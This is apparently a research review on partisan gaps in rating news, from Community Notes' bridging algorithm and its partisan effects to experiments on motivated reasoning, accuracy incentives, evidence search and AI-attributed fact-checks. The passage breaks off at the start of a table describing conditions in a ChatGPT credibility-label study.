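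Draws and colleagues found that the more workers liked the politician who made a statement, the more they overrated it, with a correlation of 0.25. People generally like their own side's politicians more, so this correlation may partly reflect partisan bias. They recommend hiding the speaker's name and party where possible. This is possible with a paid panel, but a volunteer who comes across a post on X has already seen who wrote it.

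### How bridging scores a note

At first, Birdwatch displayed a note only if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A group of like-minded or coordinated users could meet that requirement. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the system that Twitter built to replace it, which uses bridging to favour notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

The system predicts how each user will rate each note:

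Predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. (A later option, "somewhat helpful", counts as 0.5, as the online explainer *Community Notes by X* describes.) The terms are:

- μ, the global intercept, reflects how readily users in general rate notes as helpful.
- i(user), the rater's intercept, is higher for a lenient rater and lower for a harsh one.
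- i(note), the note's intercept, is the helpfulness that remains after the model has accounted for everything else. This is the note's score.
- f(user) and f(note) are viewpoint factors. When they have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. When the signs differ, it goes down.

The system infers users' viewpoints from their ratings, without labels for who is liberal or conservative. It finds the values that reproduce the ratings most closely, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint factors. According to *Community Notes by X*, the resulting scale roughly matches left and right. The system also penalises large intercepts more heavily than large viewpoint factors, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared politics where it can and counts only the rest in the note's favour.

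A note needs at least five ratings to receive a status. In the core version of the company's published algorithm, the note then appears publicly if its intercept reaches 0.40.

A hypothetical example shows how a popular note can lose. Suppose μ is 0.20, all raters are equally lenient, and liberals have a viewpoint factor of −1 and conservatives +1. Note A attracts 180 liberals and 20 conservatives, while note B attracts 100 of each. Leaving the penalties aside, the model fits the two groups' averages exactly:

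| | Liberals rating it helpful | Conservatives rating it helpful | All raters | Viewpoint factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 171 of 180 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 86.5% | −0.425 | 0.325 |
| Note B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 66 of 100 (66%) | 68% | −0.02 | 0.48 |

With only two viewpoints, each intercept is the average of the liberal and conservative percentages, minus μ. Note A's intercept is (0.95 + 0.10) ÷ 2 − 0.20 = 0.325. The supermajority rule would have displayed A and rejected B, whereas bridging does the opposite. Another thousand liberal raters would raise A's overall approval but not its intercept, as long as they liked it no more than the first 180 did.

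In surveys of representative samples of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people with different politics considered the notes chosen by bridging helpful, and that bridging was better than the supermajority rule at choosing such notes. The notes also made readers less likely to agree with misleading claims. On Twitter itself, people who saw the notes were less likely to share the posts the notes were attached to.

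### What bridging costs

Bridging stops one side from pushing its own notes through, but it also lets either side block a note. If the share of conservatives who rate note B as helpful falls from 66% to 40%, the note's intercept drops to 0.35 and it disappears, however accurate it is. A note is most likely to be blocked this way when it corrects a claim that one side badly wants to believe.

This may be one reason why so few notes appear. Only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one, and a note takes 26 hours on average to appear, according to figures cited in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites simulations in which raters' preference for their own side suppressed many genuinely helpful notes. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation,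 analysed more than a year of the notes and also concluded that the system is often slow and has limited effect on polarising content.

Partisanship isn't the only reason notes stay hidden, because most never get enough ratings. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that this is also true of AI-written notes, though a larger share of them are displayed (18.0%, against 8.9% of human-written notes). Some of the notes that bridging rejects are wrong, or are replies in an argument about opinions, so hiding a note isn't always a loss.

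Organised groups can try to use the veto deliberately. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another. The researchers don't prove that the appeals worked, since a note's score can also fall as ordinary ratings come in.

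### Which party's posts get notes

X and Meta both moved from professional fact-checking to volunteer notes after complaints that fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that Republicans were still flagged more often when users of both parties had to agree. If fact-checkers' bias had produced the higher rate of sanctions against Republicans, the difference should have faded under that requirement.

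They examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading. They inferred the posters' politics mainly from the accounts they followed, and used a language model to settle disagreements between two methods of doing so. The imbalance was larger among the notes that passed the bridging test:

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
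| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that reached helpful status | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

People wrote about 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and each note was about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful, so Republicans received 2.3 times as many helpful notes. The difference in helpfulness ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for the topic and for the poster's follower count, number of posts and verified status. The imbalance was greatest for health, where 81.9% of the helpful notes were on Republicans' posts, and smallest for the economy, at 63.7%.

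Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading content. They reject the explanation that Republicans post more, because Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394. They also reject a surplus of Democratic volunteers as the cause, because that imbalance in notes should then have shrunk once notes needed support from both sides, but it grew.

Science 2.0's opinion piece *Social media savvy Democrats request Community Notes on Twitter twice as often* argues that Democrats mobilise more to demand notes and that Republicans are only caught more often. The title misreads the finding, which concerns the party of the people who wrote the posts, not the notes. The objection itself is reasonable for proposed notes, since a surplus of liberal volunteers would lead to more notes on Republicans' posts. It explains less about the notes rated helpful. For example,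 users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 reached helpful status.

Bridging still doesn't fully settle the matter. It adjusts for raters' viewpoints but not for the skill of the people who write the notes. If Republicans' posts attract more experienced writers, the notes on them may be better sourced and succeed more often. Democrats might also reject notes on their own party's posts more uniformly than Republicans do on theirs, in which case fewer notes on Democrats would pass even if the posts were equally misleading. The researchers' adjustments don't account for either possibility.

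The figure of 2.3 also needs some care. The random sample counted every post equally, regardless of how many people saw it, and widely seen posts probably attract more notes. The researchers also used only one of their methods to classify the people in that sample. When they used that method alone for the notes, the ratio was 1.7, so 1.7 is the fairer comparison. Neither ratio measures how much more misinformation Republicans share, but Renault and colleagues' explanation still seems the most likely, because it accounts for the imbalance in both proposed and helpful notes and agrees with earlier studies that relied on fact-checkers.

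### Writing notes with party labels shown or hidden

The Birdwatch and Community Notes studies observe people who differ in many ways besides party. Juncosa and colleagues instead ran an experiment with 432 Democrats and Republicans recruited on Prolific. Each participant first worked alone to write a note on a political post. The researchers then randomly paired participants with someone from the same party or the other one, and had each pair agree on a joint note over chat. Participants could see their partner's party in only half of the conditions.

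A panel of experts and 1,610 Democrats and Republicans rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10. The experts gave the individual notes 2.9 on average and the joint notes 3.4. Since the writers all worked alone first, some of that improvement may have come from trying the task a second time.

The order can't explain the effect of the labels, because it was the same whether people saw them or not. Showing the labels removed most or all of the improvement:

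| Who rated the notes | Improvement with party hidden | Improvement with party shown |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Democrats | 0.45 | −0.045 |
| Republicans | 0.54 | −0.037 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The experts saw the same pattern as the partisan raters, so the labels probably made the notes worse rather than just less appealing to one party.

Mixed pairs had an advantage only on posts from Republican accounts, where the experts rated their improvement at 0.78, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. On posts from Democratic accounts, the mix made no significant difference. The advantage barely reached significance and came from one of several comparisons, so it is much less certain than the effect of the labels.

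It isn't clear why the labels made the notes improve less. Pairs who saw the labels expanded their notes less, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for length and the number of links. Those pairs also disagreed somewhat more in their chats and talked more about party identity, though the differences weren't significant. The labels reduced the improvement even among pairs from the same party, so hostility towards political opponents can't be the whole explanation.

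## Why liberals and conservatives rate the same article differently

Whether a platform can shrink the partisan gap depends on what causes it. Evidence should help raters who haven't heard the relevant facts, but it will do little for those who know the facts and still answer in a way that supports their party.

### Six explanations

Suppose an article reports that crime fell in cities that took in refugees, and liberals find it more credible than conservatives do. Researchers most often attribute such differences to motivated reasoning, processing information in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The table compares this explanation with five others.

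| Explanation | Why the two sides differ | Would better information shrink the gap? | Would paying for accuracy shrink it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | They want different things to be true | Not much, because people can explain it away | Partly, if people can control the bias |
| Different prior beliefs | They judge the article by what they already believe | Yes, if the evidence is strong | No |
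| Inattention | They answer on a quick impression, which may follow party lines | Only if they stop to consider it | Yes, if it makes them think |
| Trust in different sources | They believe different outlets | Yes, if both sides trust where it comes from | No |
| Unequal knowledge | They have heard different facts | Yes | No, unless they look things up |
| Cheering | They give the answer that flatters their party, whatever they believe | No | Yes |

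More than one of these explanations can apply to the same rater. They also reinforce one another, since someone who trusts only outlets they agree with will learn different facts and then use those facts to judge the next article.

### Prior beliefs can look like bias

A person who favours news that fits their politics may simply be judging it against what they already believe. *Reasoning about climate change* points out that when a report contradicts much of what someone knows about a topic, it can be rational for them to conclude that the source is unreliable.

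A hypothetical example shows how large a gap this can produce. A liberal thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and a conservative thinks it is 20% likely. Both then read it in an outlet they have never heard of. Each begins by assuming an even chance that the outlet is always right and an even chance that its reports are no better than coin flips. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives these results:

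| | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Belief in the claim after reading | 92% | 43% |
| Trust in the outlet before reading | 50% | 50% |
| Trust in the outlet after reading | 62% | 29% |

Neither reader favoured a party, and both did the same calculation. The report narrowed the gap between their beliefs about the claim from 60 points to 49. But it created a 33-point gap in how much they trust the outlet, and a researcher who asked only about trust might mistake that gap for bias.

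If an effect of political identity disappears once researchers control for prior beliefs, it is not evidence of motivated reasoning. *Reasoning about climate change* cites a correlational study in which more sophisticated thinkers no longer showed more partisan bias after researchers controlled for prior beliefs about the climate. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, counts Tappin, Pennycook and Rand among the researchers who think that motivated reasoning matters much less than unmotivated causes such as differences in prior beliefs.

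The objection doesn't prove that people are impartial, because their politics may have shaped their prior beliefs. If so, controlling for those beliefs hides some of the bias.

### Reflection and inattention

Some psychologists think careful thought makes partisan bias worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons to believe what suits them. If so, reflective people should be more likely to believe false news that favours their side. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) tested this prediction with 3,446 Mechanical Turk workers.

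The workers rated the accuracy of true and false headlines, some of which favoured Democrats and others Republicans. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. One question is how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

The prediction failed. Among Clinton supporters, reflection correlated at −0.25 with belief in false pro-Democratic headlines in the first study and at −0.20 in the second. Among Trump supporters, its correlation with belief in false pro-Republican headlines was −0.08 in the first study, which wasn't statistically significant, and −0.14 in the second. Reflective people on both sides were better at telling true headlines from false ones. They seemed to respond to a headline's plausibility, since its slant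 made little difference to whether they believed it more or less than other people did.

Pennycook and Rand conclude that people fall for false news because they fail to think. That may explain who believes false news, but not why liberals and conservatives differ. Both groups rated false headlines from their own side as more accurate than those from the other side, which Pennycook and Rand suggest may be due to different prior beliefs.

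They also found that people were better at telling true from false among headlines that favoured their own side, which they count as evidence against motivated reasoning. But people could know more about these stories and still believe all of them too readily. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* mentions two reanalyses of the data, in which Rathje and colleagues and, separately, Gawronski argue that the original work underestimated the influence of partisanship.

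Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. Reflective people were much better at telling true headlines from false ones. A headline's agreement with a person's politics had no clear effect on that ability, but it made people readier to call the headline true (a coefficient of 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.37). This effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

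This congruence effect was somewhat stronger among reflective people, with an interaction coefficient of 0.16. This gives some support to the idea that reflection can strengthen partisan bias, but Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and several large studies have failed to find it. Hubeny and colleagues found no robust link between cognitive reflection and people's bias towards their own side. On balance, getting raters to think harder should make their ratings more accurate, but there is little reason to expect it to close the partisan gap.

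Familiarity is another cause that doesn't involve motivated reasoning. In the six pooled experiments that measured it, people were much more inclined to call a headline true if they had seen it before (a coefficient of 1.03). Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that if people mostly see news that suits their side, familiarity could explain some or all of the congruence effect.

### A test that removes prior beliefs

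Thaler designed an experiment in which differences in prior belief should not matter. Participants answered factual questions, many of them political. One question gave the US murder rate in 2008, 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each participant gave a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

Participants then received a message saying that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The computer randomly picked the sender to be either "True News", which always sent the correct message, or "Fake News", which always sent the wrong one. Participants had to say how likely it was that their message had come from True News.

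The message gives them nothing to go on. Someone who has guessed 50 sees an even chance that the answer is higher, so either sender is equally likely to say "greater". If each sender also had an even chance of being picked, then:

P(True News | "greater") = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The same is true of someone who guessed 70. Because the message refers to each person's own guess, liberals and conservatives with different beliefs should all give the same answer, whichever message they get.

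In Thaler's experiment, the 897 participants who preferred one party trusted messages 9.1 percentage points more when they suited that party. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later and found the same pattern.

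Participants probably weren't just cheering for their party, because accurate answers raised their chance of winning $10. Half of the participants also guessed again after seeing the message. Anyone who wanted to cheer could have done so in the first guess and would have had no reason to move further in their party's favor, yet participants followed messages that suited their party more often than messages that didn't.

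An alternative that is harder to exclude is that the message may have made people think again about the question, which brought them closer to their party's view. Participants spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), which counts against this explanation but doesn't refute it.

The experiment provides good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap in news ratings motivated reasoning causes, because a real article contains evidence and usually has a publisher readers know. The messages contained no information, but participants were slightly more likely to follow one that took them away from the average guess than one that brought them towards it, so uninformative help can push people further apart.

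### Paying for accuracy

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to set party loyalty aside and pay attention, but it can't teach them facts. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, by Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, reports four experiments on such payments with 3,364 Americans. Paid participants earned 50 cents for judging at least 13 of 16 headlines correctly and a dollar for at least 15.

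In the first experiment, unpaid participants believed an average of 1.91 more headlines that favoured their own side than headlines that favoured the other. Among paid participants, the gap was 1.31, or 31% smaller. Most of the reduction came from true headlines that favoured the other side, which unpaid participants believed 38% of the time and paid participants 52% of the time. In the pooled data from all four experiments, payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines.

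Roughly 30% of the gap on these headlines therefore came from something that a dollar payment can change, which could be cheering, inattention or motivated reasoning that people can suppress. Inattention was probably part of it, because paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline.

Paid participants may also have been guessing what fact-checkers would say. To test this, Rathje and colleagues offered some participants no money but told them that most people value accuracy and that they would get feedback on their answers. Acceptance of true news from the other side rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% with payment. The researchers infer that guessing can't explain the whole effect of payment. But the promise of feedback might also have encouraged people to guess what fact-checkers would say, and the unpaid version didn't significantly reduce the overall partisan gap.

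Rathje and colleagues also report that payment closed 52% of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals. That figure compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Payment improved liberals' answers as well, so comparing paid conservatives with paid liberals would show a smaller reduction.

In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) suspected that paying for accuracy would reduce the partisan gap less when people could not already know the answer. They took 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals, rewrote half to state the opposite, and asked 350 workers which were true. Some workers received a flat fee, while others gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Paying for accuracy reduced the partisan gap by 33.5%.

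A second experiment, with 402 new participants, raised the stakes to $1.50 per answer, and the gap shrank by only 21.6%. Participants' remaining bias cost them an average of $7.20 each. In a third experiment, participants could call any statement false at no cost, so anyone who was unsure had a safe option. The gap persisted, which suggests that many people held their mistaken beliefs with some confidence.

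The results support Stein and colleagues' conclusion that most partisan disagreement is sincere. They give less support to the idea that unfamiliar claims differ from familiar ones, because the reductions of 22% to 34% are close to those Rathje and colleagues found with headlines already in circulation.

A sincere belief may still be biased. Someone who expects immigration to raise crime will sincerely doubt a new study that finds the opposite, whether that expectation comes from evidence or from loyalty. The roughly 70% of the gap that remains when people are paid for accuracy could reflect prior beliefs, unequal knowledge or trust in different sources. It could also reflect motivated reasoning that people can't suppress, as Thaler's participants apparently couldn't.

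### Trust in different sources

A rater's trust in a publisher can affect the rating before the rater has considered the claim. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, liberals and conservatives each rated misinformation from sources on their own side as more accurate than the other group did. People found sources that shared their politics more credible, which helped explain the gap in accuracy ratings.

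A political label on its own seems to have a weaker effect. In *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks (2023) presented politically neutral articles as if they came from a small regional paper, the *Quad City Times*. Some readers saw a label describing the article as leaning left, right or centre, and others saw none. Liberals gave the articles an average credibility of 5.24 out of 7 without a label and 4.64 with a right-leaning one. Conservatives gave them 4.94 and 5.36, but that difference wasn't significant.

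Each combination of label and ideology had only about 44 readers, and even the liberals' response to the labels as a whole was not quite statistically significant. A follow-up with slanted articles found no consistent effect on credibility. The labels came from a browser extension that readers probably didn't know, whereas people have often had years to form an opinion of CNN or Fox News.

Draws and colleagues recommended hiding a speaker's name and party from raters, and a platform could hide the publisher too, but this would make ratings less accurate. Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they could see the source, and that seeing it helped Republicans more than Democrats. A better solution might be to add evidence from somewhere both sides trust. Part of AI's appeal is that it could provide such evidence if people see it as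 neutral.

### The Michigan evidence-search experiment

The experiments on reflection, payment and labels gave raters no extra evidence about the news itself. Resnick and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, tested the effect of providing such evidence. Their experiment, with 1,301 raters, used their plain rating task as the control and compared it with two other versions.

| | No research | Own search | Reviewing others' links |
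|---|---|---|---|
| Task before rating | Skim the article for about a minute | Skim it, then search for up to five minutes and paste in the best link | Skim it, then choose the most convincing of up to four links |
| Raters | 404 | 500 | 397 |
| Pay per article | $0.50 | $1 | $1 |
| Liberal–conservative correlation | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.782–0.851 | 0.846–0.899 | 0.878–0.926 |

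All three versions used the same panels of eighteen raters from each political group. The researchers asked searchers to look for evidence on both sides. For each article, they then gave reviewers the links that were most popular among liberal, moderate and conservative searchers and among searchers overall, though these often overlapped. Reviewers therefore had a good chance of seeing a page they would not have looked for themselves.

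Both kinds of research brought the two sides closer together. To check whether a few unusual articles explained this, the researchers redrew the set of articles at random 500 times. Searching produced a higher correlation than no research in 99.8% of the redrawn sets, and reviewing links produced a higher correlation than searching in 99.0%.

A rise from 0.819 to 0.904 may sound modest, but a little algebra suggests otherwise. Let S be the part of an article's score that the two sides share and P be half the difference between them, so that liberals' mean is S + P and conservatives' is S − P. If S and P are unrelated across articles, then:

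Correlation = (variance of S − variance of P) ÷ (variance of S + variance of P)

The variance of P is about 10% of the variance of S at a correlation of 0.819, 7% at 0.876, and 5% at 0.904. Reviewing links therefore halved partisan disagreement relative to what the two sides had in common.

"Relative" matters because the ratio also falls if S becomes more spread out, which probably happened to some extent. With research, raters agreed on a verdict of 1 or 7 for many more articles and gave fewer middle scores. The shared scores would have had to spread about 40% more widely to account for the whole rise, which seems a lot. But some of the improvement may have come from clearer verdicts rather than a smaller difference in points.

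Individual raters also agreed with one another more after doing research, but less random noise explains little of the improvement. Dividing each correlation by the one expected between two randomly chosen groups of eighteen gives roughly 0.88, 0.93 and 0.95, a rise nearly as large as the one in the original correlations.

### Where research helped and where it didn't

The overall figures don't show the large differences between kinds of article. The first collection was the set of Facebook articles that Allen and colleagues used. The second came from Godel's team and included both mainstream and low-quality sites.

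| Articles | No research | Own search | Reviewing others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| First collection, non-political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second collection, all | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Second collection, low-quality sites only | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Research helped most on Facebook's political articles, where it was most needed. It made almost no difference in the second collection as a whole, although the correlation rose for articles from low-quality sites. The subsets contain only about 100 to 165 articles each, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

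The age of the articles might explain part of the contrast. Articles in the second collection were a few weeks to a few months old when people rated them, and many of Facebook's were older. Resnick and colleagues warn that searching might help less soon after publication.

### Other readings of the result

More people dropped out of the search version or failed its entry quiz, so 28% of those assigned to it qualified, compared with 41% for the plain task. The people who remained may have been more diligent or skilled, and such people might agree more across party lines even without searching. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

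The objection about selection hardly applies to the raters who reviewed links. About 39% of them qualified, nearly the same share as for the plain task, and they showed the highest agreement of any group. Evidence therefore seems to bring liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together, even if selection contributed to the result for raters who searched.

It is less clear why evidence has this effect. Resnick and colleagues can't separate bias from unequal knowledge in either the part of the gap that remained or the part that disappeared. Unequal knowledge and different prior beliefs both predict that evidence will narrow the gap.

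Extra effort may also have played a part. People who searched or reviewed links spent longer on each article, and the experiment had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about the article without new evidence. Such a group would have helped separate the effect of information from that of attention. The result still counts against the idea that the gap consists mostly of partisan cheering, or of motivated reasoning so strong that people dismiss whatever they read.

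Comparisons with four journalists, who had also searched for evidence, suggest that differences in knowledge explain the gap. When raters did no research, even eighteen conservatives together could not predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could. Five or six conservatives could match the journalist after searching, and about ten could after reviewing links. It took three or four liberals without research and about two after either kind of research. Both sides therefore moved towards the journalists. But if search engines mostly return mainstream coverage, raters might have moved that way whether or not the journalists were right.

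On Facebook's political articles, liberals and conservatives agreed more with each other after doing research, but no more with the journalists. The correlation between a single rater and a single journalist was 0.42 with no research, 0.43 after searching and 0.42 after reviewing links. Perhaps raters of both parties relied on the same misleading pages, or perhaps the journalists had biases of their own.

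### The benchmark for AI assistance

An AI system that finds and summarises evidence does much the same job as the people who supplied the links, so the fair comparison is with raters who have seen evidence chosen by humans. If AI summaries raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.86, raters who used them would do better than unaided raters but worse than raters given four links chosen by strangers.

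To improve on the human methods for these articles, AI assistance would need to raise the correlation above 0.90 overall and above about 0.80 on Facebook's political articles. A test on other articles would need its own comparison group, because correlations depend on which articles people rate. The human methods cost an extra 50 cents per rating, and searchers spend up to five minutes on each one, so an AI tool that only matched these methods could still be worth using if it were cheaper or faster. It would be most valuable on new political stories, because there may be few useful pages about them to find.

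## The case that AI assistance narrows the partisan gap

Partisans can dismiss a fact-check they dislike as the work of the other side. Those who expect AI to narrow the partisan gap think its fact-checks are harder to dismiss this way, because people see a machine as politically neutral. If they are right, people should discount unwelcome verdicts less when they come from an AI than when they come from a journalist. Most of the supporting experiments measure trust in fact-checks, though, and few measure ratings of the news itself.

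### Why a neutral source would narrow the gap

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that machines are more objective than people. Someone can make this assumption without trusting machines more overall. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but thought the AI journalists were less biased.

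A hypothetical example shows how perceived neutrality could affect ratings. A rater gives a congruent headline 7 out of 10 and an equally accurate incongruent headline 5. The rater then learns that a source has given both headlines a 3, and moves part of the way towards that score:

New rating = old rating + weight × (source's score − old rating)

A score of 3 is unwelcome for the congruent headline and welcome for the incongruent one. Suppose the rater gives a human fact-checker's verdict a weight of 0.2 when it is unwelcome and 0.6 when it is welcome, but gives an AI's verdict a weight of 0.4 either way.

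| | No help | Human fact-checker | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent headline | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Incongruent headline | 5.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Partisan gap | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The fact-checker's verdict widens the gap because the rater accepts it mainly when it suits them. The AI's verdict has a weight of 0.4, so it shrinks the gap by 40%. A weight of only 0.1, applied whether or not the verdict suits the rater, would leave the gap at 1.8. A source therefore needs some influence as well as a reputation for neutrality to narrow the gap much.

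Calling a source AI doesn't seem to increase its influence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people's views of policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and telling people that AI or a human had written them made no significant difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people who thought they were talking to a human lost 5.88 percentage points more confidence in the conspiracy theory than those who knew they were talking to AI. These results suggest that the weight people give to a source being AI may be modest. They don't refute the neutral-source argument, which is about how evenly people accept verdicts rather than how much they accept them on average.

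### Trust in AI fact-checks

Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) tested the argument by varying only the named source of a fact-check. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, 645 Americans read a social media post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, then read a correction attributed to human experts, AI, a crowd, or experts working with AI.

Participants found a correction less credible when it refuted a negative claim about the other party. This partisan difference was significantly smaller when the correction was attributed to AI or a crowd, but it remained when the correction was attributed to experts, with or without AI. Average credibility was almost the same for AI (3.89) as for experts (3.86), so the AI label reduced the partisan difference without making the corrections less credible overall.

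The results for the other two labels complicate the explanation. The crowd label also reduced the partisan difference, even though a crowd is made up of people, many of them partisan. Perhaps participants were reacting against experts more than they were trusting machines. The result for experts working with AI fits that reading, since adding AI did not remove the difference. A platform that has professionals check its AI's verdicts might therefore lose the benefit by telling users about the checks.

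The same three researchers found a similar pattern with fact-checks about COVID-19. In *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023) report that naming AI or a consensus of users as the source reduced partisan differences in credibility, compared with naming human experts.

*Fact-checking in the age of AI* (Moon and Kahlor, 2025) extended the idea to false posts about climate change, nuclear energy and COVID-19 that made one party look bad. Participants read a post and then a fact-check that cited either human scientists or AI. Partisanship again had less influence on whether people believed and accepted the fact-check when it cited AI. According to the University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, people also had less trust in stories that helped their own party after an AI fact-check had refuted them. Of these results,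 this one comes closest to showing a narrower partisan gap in news ratings.

The three studies agree, but Moon worked on all of them, so they are not fully independent. They also mostly measure trust in the correction, which can change without a matching change in how people rate the news. In earlier research on partisan fact-checkers, even a warning from the other side's fact-checker narrowed the gap in accuracy ratings, which shows that raters can think a fact-checker is biased and still lower a headline's score.

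The comparison group also matters, because these researchers compared AI fact-checks with human ones, whereas the interaction effect compares ratings made with and without AI. In the hypothetical example above, switching from the human fact-checker to AI cuts the gap by 1.2 points, but adding AI where there was no help cuts it by only 0.8. An AI verdict could even widen the gap and still appear to narrow it when compared with a human verdict that widened it more.

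### Partisan reactions to AI sources

Other experiments show that an AI source doesn't remove partisan bias. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation followed by an AI verdict. Participants' views of the verdict and the AI still depended partly on whether the misinformation suited their politics. The study had no human fact-checker for comparison, so the bias could have been smaller than with a human one.

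Zhu and colleagues also varied the sources the AI cited. When the fake news favoured the participant's own side, the correction was more effective if the AI cited a source from that side. People may care which side an AI's sources are on even if they see the AI itself as neutral.

In *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, Jia and Liu (2021) showed 511 Americans 15 headlines about Donald Trump and asked how biased they were. The headlines were attributed to a human, an algorithm, or an algorithm with human help. Opposing partisans disagreed about how biased the slanted headlines were, whichever author was named. For anti-Trump headlines, the size of the disagreement varied with the named author, so the label may have had some influence. Participants also found the human author more credible than either kind of algorithm.

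That experiment took place in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, and some of its computer-generated headlines were ungrammatical. People's expectations of AI have changed since then. The result is still a reason for caution, because Jia and Liu had expected greater disagreement for human authors.

### Republicans and AI fact-checks

Republicans are the obvious group to test the argument on, since so many of them think fact-checkers are biased. Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments with 3,978 participants. The researchers described fact-checks as human work, as written by AI, or as written by people and retrieved by AI.

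In some cases, knowing that AI was involved made Republicans see less political bias in the fact-checks. The fact-checks also improved people's discernment whether or not AI was involved, even among participants who did not already view AI favourably. But greater discernment doesn't imply a smaller partisan gap.

In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media site in September 2025. Each participant saw 17 invented posts endorsing real statements by Trump, 12 of them false and five true. Some posts had a label that named fact-checkers, other users or AI as its source. Hegemann recorded whether participants reacted to, reposted or commented on each post.

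Participants engaged with 57.5% of the false posts that had no label. AI labels reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, labels from other users by 2.1, and labels from fact-checkers by 1.0, which was not statistically significant. Hegemann had predicted that AI would do worse than fact-checkers, partly because Yaqub and colleagues had found in 2020 that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share posts.

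The main analysis left out 241 people who engaged with nothing. When Hegemann included them, the fact-checkers' labels also had a significant effect (1.5 points), though the effect of AI's labels was still larger (2.8 points). In both analyses, AI's advantage over fact-checkers was little more than one point.

In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and labels from other users worked about as well as AI labels. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of belief, since a critical comment counts the same as a like.

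Above all, the experiment can't show whether the partisan gap changed, because it included no Democrats and no posts that favoured them. AI labels might have reduced Republicans' engagement with false anti-Trump posts by the same 2.3 points, leaving the difference between the two kinds of post unchanged.

### ChatGPT's credibility labels

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, had about 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. This makes their experiment more relevant to crowd ratings than studies of trust in fact-checks. They randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

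| Condition | What participants saw with each headline |
|---|---|
| Control | No credibility label |
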